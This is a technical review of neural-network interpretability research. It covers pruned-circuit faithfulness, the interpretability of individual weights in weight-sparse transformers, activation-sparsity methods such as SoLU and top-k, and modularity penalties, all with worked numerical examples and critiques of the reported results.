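Part of the problem may come from the model's final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size just before the output. Pruning removes most of the contributions to the stream, which makes it smaller. The layer then divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains.

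Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to a channel that favours "her", and the layer then divides the total by 10, giving a final value of 1. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and also reduces the divisor to 1, the final value is still 1. That node now appears sufficient for a job that ten nodes share in the original model, where it contributes only 0.1. The rescaling that Gao and colleagues apply to each pruned circuit's output can strengthen a weak signal in a similar way.

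To prevent this amplification, Drori recorded the divisors from the original model and used them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the pronoun test's same-gender prompts, reusing the divisors made circuits behave more like the original model when it had 3,072 residual channels, but less like it when it had 1,024.

Drori found the second result surprising. One possible explanation for the result is that the pruning settings were tuned once for each model and task and then used for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run. Drori still thinks freezing the divisors is right in principle, although it doesn't make pruning reliable.

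### How much of this applies to OpenAI's circuits?

Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used averages, so their circuits may have these faults less often.

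However, averages are not always safer. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size in ordinary dense models. They measured which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts, then checked how often a standard faithfulness score rated the worse one higher.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
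|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Choosing "Mary" or "John" | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |

Replacing removed signals with signals from other prompts gave the fewest errors on both tasks. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because Geng and colleagues also used it to decide which circuit was better. They attribute many of the errors to "context distortion", in which ablation changes the inputs to the remaining nodes. Restoring selected signals from the intact model eliminated 96 of the 100 errors they had chosen for this test.

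Gao and colleagues recognize that replacing the activations of removed nodes with their averages can put a network into states that never occur normally. They argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so it should make circuits look worse. That seems right for an arbitrary set of removed nodes. But pruning tries many sets and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the unusual cases in which the replacement helps.

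The necessity test, in which removing a circuit damaged performance, is good evidence that the model uses those nodes, but it doesn't establish that the circuit describes how the model uses them. Suppose nodes A, B and C contribute +3, −3 and +2 to the evidence for "her", and the model chooses "her" when the total is positive. Keeping only A gives +3, so A is sufficient. Removing only A gives −1, so A is also necessary. A description that mentions only A would therefore pass both tests, but it would omit that B cancels A in the intact model and that C contributes the remaining +2.

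A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of a single average. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and that full confidence will require some version of it. Other proposals choose the nodes to ablate at random or with an adversary.

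Completeness is an even stricter test. It requires a circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same parts are removed from both. A circuit with 30 nodes has about a billion subsets to test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness computationally intractable and compares outputs instead. Matching outputs are a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same algorithm.

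OpenAI's bracket circuit is less open to these doubts, because its description predicted errors in the unpruned model.

Some evidence also suggests that circuits extracted from sparse models can be used to identify parts with specific jobs. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose steps in simple logical proofs, some of which needed one rule and others several. In a sparse model, they removed the nodes that appeared in circuits for combining rules but not in circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy fell on proofs that needed several rules but stayed largely intact on those that needed one.

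It was much harder to say whether two models had the same circuit. When Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense and a sparse model, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

Drori's conclusion is limited to the pruning method, and the results leave open whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One candidate measure identified the 20 nodes whose removal was most damaging and calculated what share of them a circuit contained. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active on most text, so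 they may only keep the network's activations in their normal range.

### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to study sparse models is to avoid task circuits altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They tested nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models as follows:

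1. Set one weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
2. Give a language model the passages that account for 90 percent of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask it for 100 candidate descriptions, each written as a short Python function that returns true or false for every token.
4. Score the candidates and test the best one on new text.

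The scoring uses the loss of four versions of the model. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_yes is the loss when the weight is active only where the description is true, and L_no is the loss when it is active only where the description is false.

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_no − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, meaning that the weight has its effect where the description is true and nowhere else. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes at 0.75 or above. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the description was that the current token is `import` or `from`. Keeping the weight only at those tokens preserved its entire effect on the loss, and keeping it only at all other tokens preserved none.

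A description that was always true would also get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any description that is true for more than half of the tokens. A random description that is true for half of the tokens would have a recovery and an inverse of about 0.5, so it would score about 0.5 and fail.

They wrote each description using one sample of text, then tested it on a second sample and on ten more after that. The strictest figure, which they call the robust rate, includes only weights whose average score on those ten samples reliably meets the standard.

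| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The single-sample results match the ranges in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the abstract of the conference version. The robust rates are lower for every model, with the largest drops in the dense ones. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples of text. In Pythia, only 47 percent did, so about half of the variation depended on which text was used.

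Drori's two models share an architecture and training text. Comparing them is therefore especially useful, and it suggests that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, even in a model whose pruned circuits can be misleading.

Some of the difference could arise because each weight in a sparse model tends to matter more, which makes its effect easier to measure. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the robust test, and the dense models had hardly any weights with such large effects. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights of similar impact. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions, but the sparse and dense models stayed in the same order.

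### What the descriptions leave out

Even in OpenAI's model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that weights fixed at zero are trivial to explain, so the great majority of all weights have an explanation. If 99 percent of the weights are zero, for instance, fewer than 1 percent remain unexplained. This is true but not very informative, since the zeros do no computation.

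Some failures probably reflect the limits of the test. A short Python function can check for a word or a quotation mark but can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit reduces the chance of a closing quote while a string is still open. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could check only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also check up to eight previous tokens.

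The text may also have been a poor match for OpenAI's model, whose training data is not public. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used an existing collection of Python code. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, such collections contain many words this model never saw in training, and replacing them made its neurons' strongest responses easier to interpret.

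A more basic limitation is that the descriptions cover only when a weight matters and leave out what it computes. A reader who knows that a weight matters at `import` still doesn't know which predictions it makes more likely, or how the next layer uses its contribution. Removing one weight at a time can also miss a weight if other weights compensate for its loss, as happens with neurons and attention heads.

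Studying weights can nevertheless correct a first impression of a neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on words such as "announced" and "whispered", so it appears to detect verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six increased its activity on verbs of speech, three reduced it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven responded to commas and full stops. One of the other four was for "would" and "could", but its description recovered only 27 percent of the weight's effect. The remaining 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

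## Do penalties on activity give each neuron one meaning?

The neuron that seemed to detect verbs of speech looked simpler from its strongest responses than from its input weights. Most research on limiting activity has the same weakness, because it judges neurons mainly by their strongest responses. The limits do make more neurons respond to one recognizable concept when strongly active, but there is much less evidence about weak responses or about the parts of a network that the limits don't apply to.

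### Three ways to limit activity

An L1 penalty of strength λ on activations discourages activity, but an input can still activate many neurons if that reduces the task loss enough. A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A competitive activation function lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer without a fixed cutoff.

Suppose a feature produces a pattern of length 2 in a layer of four neurons, either on one neuron or spread evenly over all four. The last row uses SoLU, a competitive activation function from Anthropic.

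| Rule | On one neuron: (2, 0, 0, 0) | Spread out: (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | adds 2λ to the loss | adds 4λ to the loss |
| Top-k with k = 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | one neuron stays at 1, the rest become 0 |
| SoLU | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

All three rules favour putting the feature on one neuron, but that neuron can still respond to an unrelated feature on other inputs.

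### Softmax linear units

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns each neuron's input into a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

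For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 114.6. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives each large neuron a share of 0.476 and each small one 0.024. Multiplying these shares by the inputs gives (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), so the large values are now about eighty times the small ones, up from four times. Large activations suppress small ones because all the neurons have the same denominator, and the largest inputs make up most of it. If all four inputs were 1, each neuron would get a share of 0.25, about ten times what the small ones get here.

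The researchers trained SoLU models and ordinary ones with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At each of five sizes, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each type of model without knowing which type a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest responses.

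| Model size | Ordinary models | SoLU models |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons in each group, the nine-point difference at 64 layers could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader is less likely to recognize in two minutes.

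### What the normalization layer let through

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and larger models were affected more. Adding a normalization layer straight after SoLU made them perform like ordinary models within 5 percent of their own size, and the loss usually differed by no more than about 0.01 nats.

However, this layer partly reverses what SoLU does. It subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change its output. For example, SoLU turns a weak pattern, (1, 1, 0, 0), into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and a strong one, (5, 5, 0, 0), into about (2.48, 2.48, 0, 0). The normalization layer then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1).

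The repaired model would therefore give the same outputs with x × exp(x) in place of SoLU, because SoLU's denominator scales every activation in the layer equally and normalization removes the scale. The denominator does change the activations before normalization, which are the ones the researchers rated.

The exponential in the numerator still makes a strongly active neuron's output far larger than a weakly active one's on the same input. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that the models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present. Features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present, and normalization then restores their size.

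To test this idea, the researchers examined passages that activated neurons weakly as well as strongly. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the researchers found the difference striking. Models also did worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalization let them through, which the researchers took as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

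SoLU made some features much easier to find. The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models. In early layers of SoLU models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But features spread over many neurons probably became harder to find, and anyone who looked only at SoLU's output could miss them and believe they understood the whole layer.

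Elhage and colleagues considered this a net improvement, but they later became more pessimistic about their rating method. A neuron's strong activations can have one meaning while its weak ones have several, especially if researchers chose the architecture because it gives strong activations a single meaning. The Anthropic team has since concluded that encouraging sparse activations is not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons.

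### Training for or against selective neurons

Limits on activity affect a neuron's meaning only indirectly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead trained image classifiers directly for or against neurons that prefer one class of image. They scored each neuron by:

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Training minimized the task loss minus α times the average selectivity, so a negative α penalized selective neurons and a positive α rewarded them.

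Penalizing selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped:

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

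Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest reward tested. With a strong reward, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. The reward also left many neurons in ResNet20 permanently inactive, but accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos prevented this with a variant of the ReLU.

A penalty on individual neurons might only move selectivity into directions that combine several neurons. To check for this, researchers searched each layer for the rotation of its activations with the highest selectivity. Even the best rotation was less selective in networks trained with stronger penalties, so the penalty had removed some selectivity altogether. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity found was about the same whatever the penalty, so training may only have moved it off individual neurons there. These layers are next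 to the output layer, which has to separate the classes and which the penalty didn't cover.

Penalizing only the first three layers had about the same effect on accuracy as penalizing the whole network. Penalizing only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and lowered ResNet20's. Selective neurons therefore seem less useful in early layers than in late ones.

Selective neurons are thus weak evidence about how an image classifier works, since a network can do equally well with far fewer of them. But a neuron can have one meaning without preferring one class, so this doesn't show that giving each neuron one meaning harms performance. For example, a neuron that detects fur might respond equally to the cats, deer, dogs and horses in CIFAR-10 and to none of the other six classes, which would give it a selectivity of only 0.5. Selectivity can also be misleadingly high.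 A neuron that responds to just ten pictures of cats and nothing else would score a perfect 1.

Researchers still disagree about whether training should encourage monosemantic neurons, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites evidence on both sides. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) describes a method for improving trained models by inhibiting their most monosemantic neurons. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with activation sparsity, because reducing monosemanticity makes a single input activate more neurons.

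### Equally good networks with different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found that small networks can have different solutions with the same loss, so moving training from one to another does not raise the loss. The researchers compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Each input contained about eight features. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

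Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases (a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs). A negative bias probably keeps a neuron inactive when other features interfere with it slightly. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron responded at first, so they slowly moved the biases towards zero until some did and learning could begin. This produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, without increasing the loss.

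The best L1 penalty on activations gave similar results, but it needed careful tuning. A strong penalty hurt performance on the task, and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons. A penalty also carries the risk that training will move activity to where the penalty doesn't measure it. Starting with negative biases avoids this risk. The researchers stopped shrinking the biases halfway through training, so the rest of training optimized only the task, and moving activity in this way would have had no benefit.

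Even the cleanest networks kept a band of neurons that responded to most features, and no single neuron in it had a simple meaning. The band had 65 neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. In the main task, the neurons' combined effect was close to a linear function of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its answers.

The method also depends on having enough neurons. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, but slightly lower losses with more than 512. In a harder task involving absolute values, negative starting biases didn't reliably produce monosemantic networks unless the researchers also raised the learning rate or shrank the biases more slowly.

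### Replacing activations with codes

SoLU's hidden features were in weak activations. One way to prevent this is to remove differences in activation strength. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave selected parts of a transformer a list of learned vectors, or codes. At each token, the network replaces the current activations with the sum of the k codes closest to them in direction. Each code is either on or off, so the network can't store extra information in a code's strength.

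Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. Each state was a two-digit number, and the network read one digit at a time. Its MLPs had only 128 neurons per layer, but they found codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and the digit after it. When a state's code was active, the network had just read that state 97.1 percent of the time on average. The best matching neurons, with thresholds set to detect the same share of cases, averaged 70.5 percent. The codes may have done better partly because there were more of them to choose from, with 10,000 in each codebook.

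The codes also affected behaviour. Replacing the active codes in the MLPs with those for another state shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to what would follow that state.

However, only 64 percent of the transitions this network generated were valid, compared with 97 percent for the original. It used one code at a time in every attention head and MLP. Allowing 16 codes at a time raised the valid share to 92 percent, and allowing 128 raised it to 96 percent, but then a reader has to interpret many codes at once.

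Tamkin and colleagues used eight codes at a time in each attention head of a language model with 410 million parameters. This raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, slightly above that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The MLPs had no codebooks in this version, so they could still combine many features in continuous activations. Putting the codebooks in the MLPs instead, with 100 codes used at a time, gave a loss of 3.03.

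### Language models trained with sparse activity

Korznikov and colleagues built sparse activity into language models from the start. They trained their main model on children's stories. It has five layers, each with an MLP of 8,192 neurons, and a top-k rule allows only eight neurons in each MLP to be active on any token.

GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of the examples did, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate on average.

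| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Sparse, eight active neurons per layer | 86.6% |
| Dense, same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 66.7% |

The third row matters because the sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. The extra neurons alone explain only a small part of the improvement.

This test gives most weight to strong responses, as the ratings of SoLU neurons do, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength. But a top-k rule leaves less room for hidden features than SoLU does, because it sets all but eight activations to exactly zero.

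They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, and one dense neuron responded to signals for body parts, verbs, expressions of time and the word "again". The sparsity rule therefore seems to prevent the mixing that compression produces.

Neurons in ordinary models may already be easier to interpret than these comparisons suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well single units detect concepts across 113 tasks and eight ordinary language models. The score is the probability that a unit ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example. The best MLP neurons averaged between 0.81 and 0.86. Units from transcoders, which researchers train to find readable features, averaged between 0.76 and 0.85 and never did better than the neurons of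 the same model. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons in an ordinary model that carried out separate steps of a question, such as getting from a city to its state. However, a neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others, so these results don't establish that most neurons have one meaning.

The model of Korznikov and colleagues is sparse only in its MLPs. In their circuit tests, at most 50 MLP neurons were enough to preserve 95 percent of the probability of the right word on 14 of 15 prompts, and the median was 12. But they removed only MLP neurons and left the attention heads intact. The circuits and the neuron descriptions could therefore look just as good even if training had moved part of the computation from the MLPs into attention.

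In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) allowed only 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 channels to be active in the output of every layer except the last two. They then measured how widely each channel's activity was spread over the vocabulary. In the sparse layers of a 24-layer model, this measure was between 6 and 7, compared with more than 9 in the early layers of an ordinary model. Both this spread and the variety in meaning among a channel's preferred words rose sharply in the last two layers, which the limit didn't cover.

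Low scores on the first measure are partly automatic, because a channel that is rarely active can't respond to many different words. Changing single channels gave more direct evidence. Increasing the activity of one that responded to "work" made the model write about power plants and engines, although the text was repetitive and barely coherent.

The high scores in the last two layers could mean that computation moved there, or only that channels respond more broadly when nothing limits them. Another experiment suggests that the network depends on these layers. Takahashi and colleagues trained eight-layer models with different numbers of dense layers and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Perplexity was 19.4 when every layer was sparse, 17.1 with one dense layer at the end and 16.1 with two, compared with 14.7 for an ordinary model.

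Even with two dense layers, the largest model's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64 to 33 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. This drop is larger than the paper suggests when it describes the sparse models' accuracy as competitive, with differences of a few points.

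## Do modularity penalties produce modules with different jobs?

Modularity penalties discourage connections between groups of neurons, whereas a limit on activity changes which neurons respond to an input without restricting their connections. Researchers hope the penalties will lead each group to take on a job that a person can study separately. The idea comes partly from biology, where a long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays signals. Filan and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson for the idea that pressure to minimize connections makes biological networks modular.

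Modularity penalties can produce networks that look modular. The evidence that the modules do different jobs is much weaker, and most of it comes from small networks whose tasks already divide into separate parts.

### Charging for the length of a connection

Neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions. Exchanging two of them, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor an L1 or L2 penalty. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, placed the neurons in a plane and charged for the distance between them. Their method, called brain-inspired modular training, minimizes:

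task loss + λ Σ d × |w|

Here w is a weight and d is the length of its connection, which is the sideways distance between the two neurons plus a constant for the gap between layers. A smaller part of the penalty covers biases. If sideways distance didn't count, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

Gradient descent can weaken a long connection, but it can't move a neuron. Suppose a neuron at the right-hand edge of its layer has one input and one output, both at the left-hand edge. In the tests on formulas, a layer was 2 units wide and the gap between layers was 0.1, so each connection has a length of 2.1. If both weights are 0.5, the weighted lengths add up to 2.1. If the neuron were at the left-hand edge, they would add up to only 0.1. Small changes to the weights are unlikely to produce the shorter arrangement, because weakening the existing connections harms performance on the task before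 new ones can replace them. So every 200 steps, the method takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps each one with the neuron in that layer that gives the largest reduction in total weighted length. The swap doesn't change what the network computes.

In one test, a network had to compute two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The formulas share no inputs, and the trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. If no connections remain between the parts, the wiring alone makes them independent, because information about x₂ cannot reach y₂. But the published diagrams draw weak connections as very thin lines, so some could remain unseen.

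Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and for the two formulas, where the loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. But when the network had to compute the distance between two points, the loss rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

Modules with separate wiring can still share one job. A network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. The researchers compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if all three were reliable, the vote would still be correct after losing one. It seems more likely that each module supplies part of the evidence for every answer.

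### Neurons with similar activity become neighbours

In *Growing Brains* (2023), Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid. The network learned 20 simple cognitive tasks, many of which share steps. About 100 neurons turned out to matter, and the researchers grouped them by how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. They then checked whether neurons in the same group were close together on the grid.

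A neuron counted as isolated if none of its eight neighbours belonged to its group. The network trained with connection costs had a far smaller share of isolated neurons than 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Networks trained with an L1 penalty alone, or with no penalty, were no different from random. Comparing the average size of the groups gave the same result.

The penalty therefore arranges neurons by their activity, so an investigator knows where to look. It may not have created the division of labour, because earlier researchers found similar groups in recurrent networks trained without it. Activity is also weaker evidence of what a group does than the damage tests Saha and colleagues used, and *Growing Brains* reports no ablation of its groups.

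### Searching for circuits

If each job has its own module, the circuit for a particular job should also be easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits.

Nainani used pairs of digits such as 8 and 3 to find a circuit that detects circles. He copied one neuron's activation from a run on the 8 into a run on the 3, and measured how far this moved the output towards the output for the 8. The neurons with the largest effects formed the circuit. Nainani also looked for a circuit that detects straight lines in a similar way, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

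In the table, the output gap is the average difference between the circuit's output and the full network's, so lower is better. Sparsity ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for circuits with fewer connections.

| Training | Output gap, circles | Sparsity, circles | Output gap, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 0.864 | 7.12 |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 0.955 | 1.38 |
| L1 penalty with lengths | 1.80 | 0.982 | 1.47 |
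| Lengths and exchanges | 1.27 | 0.986 | 1.33 |

The full method has a clear advantage over the L1 penalty only for circles, although Nainani concludes that it is best on every measure. For lines, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at 1.03 to 1.63 for the full method and 1.11 to 1.65 for L1. In both tasks, the L1 penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement over the ordinary network. The search for circles took 93.8 seconds with the full method and 94.3 seconds with L1.

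The circuits were sparser partly because the networks trained with connection costs had fewer connections overall. The evaluation didn't measure whether the circuits for circles and lines occupied different modules, so it offers little evidence about specialization.

### An agent with a module for each direction

The best evidence for modules with different jobs comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents on small grids to either reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or go to the correct one of two keys. The network that chose each move had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

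They kept the exchanges of neurons but replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for a single weight of 2. With a penalty of ln(1 + |w|), ignoring length, the total is 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single weight, so training favours a few strong connections. Late in training, they pruned very weak weights and neurons, then continued training without the penalty.

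As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules for movement along different axes. Soligo and colleagues found the modules automatically by grouping neurons according to their connections, then merging neighbouring groups when this isolated them more or made them better match groups based on activity. They tested each module by setting all its parameters to −50 and observing the agent over 10,000 episodes. In one network, this reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling another module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent.

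Part of this effect is probably built in, because the modules appear to include the output neurons for their own actions. Large negative weights into those neurons would suppress the actions almost regardless of what the module computed. The behaviour of the other modules is better evidence that the modules have different jobs. When the researchers disabled one module in the obstacle tasks, the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its actions that ended in failure didn't increase, so the remaining modules could evidently still make sensible decisions.

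The separation was less clean under a weaker penalty. In one such network, disabling the module for up and down reduced those moves by 91 percent, but disabling the module for left and right reduced those moves by only 42 percent. Even under the strongest penalties, both modules in the task with two keys still used the identity of the target key, because neither could choose a direction without it.

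When modules appeared, the average return was about 12 percent lower in the two obstacle tasks, but less than 1 percent lower in the key task. The resulting networks had at least 89 percent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. In these tasks, movement along one axis is nearly independent of movement along another, so there is an obvious way to divide the work between modules.

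Sparse wiring was useful even without such a division. An agent trained to play the video game Pong developed only one module, but its diagram showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The agent was relying on the opponent's habit of following the ball, a flaw that other researchers had already noticed. Soligo and colleagues removed this input and retrained the agent, which then performed only slightly worse.

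### Penalizing eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues penalized poor clustering without giving neurons positions. It is hard to train directly on n-cut, the score for how much link strength leaves each group, because it depends on a division into groups that an algorithm has to find first. They used the eigenvalues of a matrix instead:

L_norm = I − D⁻¹A

Here I is the identity matrix, A lists the absolute weight between each pair of neurons, and D lists the total strength of each neuron's links. If the network consists of k unconnected pieces, k of the eigenvalues are zero. If weak links join the pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues are close to zero.

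For example, suppose two neurons connect to two neurons in the next layer, with straight links of strength 1 and crossed links of strength w, which is at most 1. The second-smallest eigenvalue is 2w/(1 + w). It is 1 when all the links are equally strong, 0.18 when w = 0.1 and 0 when the crossed links disappear. In this symmetrical case, it equals the n-cut for two groups. Unlike a division into groups, the eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

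The researchers added 0.1 times the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss to encourage a division into four groups. They also normalized the weights so that the clusters would be meaningful. They trained ten small networks with the penalty and ten without it on images of digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. They then compared each network with 50 copies that had shuffled weights.

| Penalty | Pruned | Average n-cut | Average for shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
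|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues write that the penalized networks were more clustered, in absolute terms and relative to shuffled versions of themselves, with little loss of accuracy. Their table supports this only in part. Without pruning, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the penalized weights reduced it further, to 8.14, so the trained arrangement was less clustered than a random arrangement of the same weights. The penalty must have changed the sizes of the weights so that even random arrangements had a low n-cut, perhaps by concentrating strength in a few connections.

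With pruning, the penalty improved the arrangement. The average difference between a network and its shuffles grew from 0.32 to 0.80, and the number of networks that beat all their shuffles rose from four to seven. But the error rate also rose, from 6.6 to 10.4 percent. The test used only very small networks because calculating eigenvalues seemed to require too much computation. The researchers later traced most of that computation to a coding problem.

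They also tried a method that needs less computation and changes only the starting weights. Each hidden neuron receives one of ten tags at random. Links between neurons with different tags start at 0.6 times their usual strength, and links between neurons with the same tag start at 4.6 times, which leaves the average unchanged. After normal training, fully connected networks were more clustered than usual, even relative to their shuffled versions, and no less accurate. The method did much less for convolutional networks. Because the tags are random, the groups initially have no relation to any part of the task.

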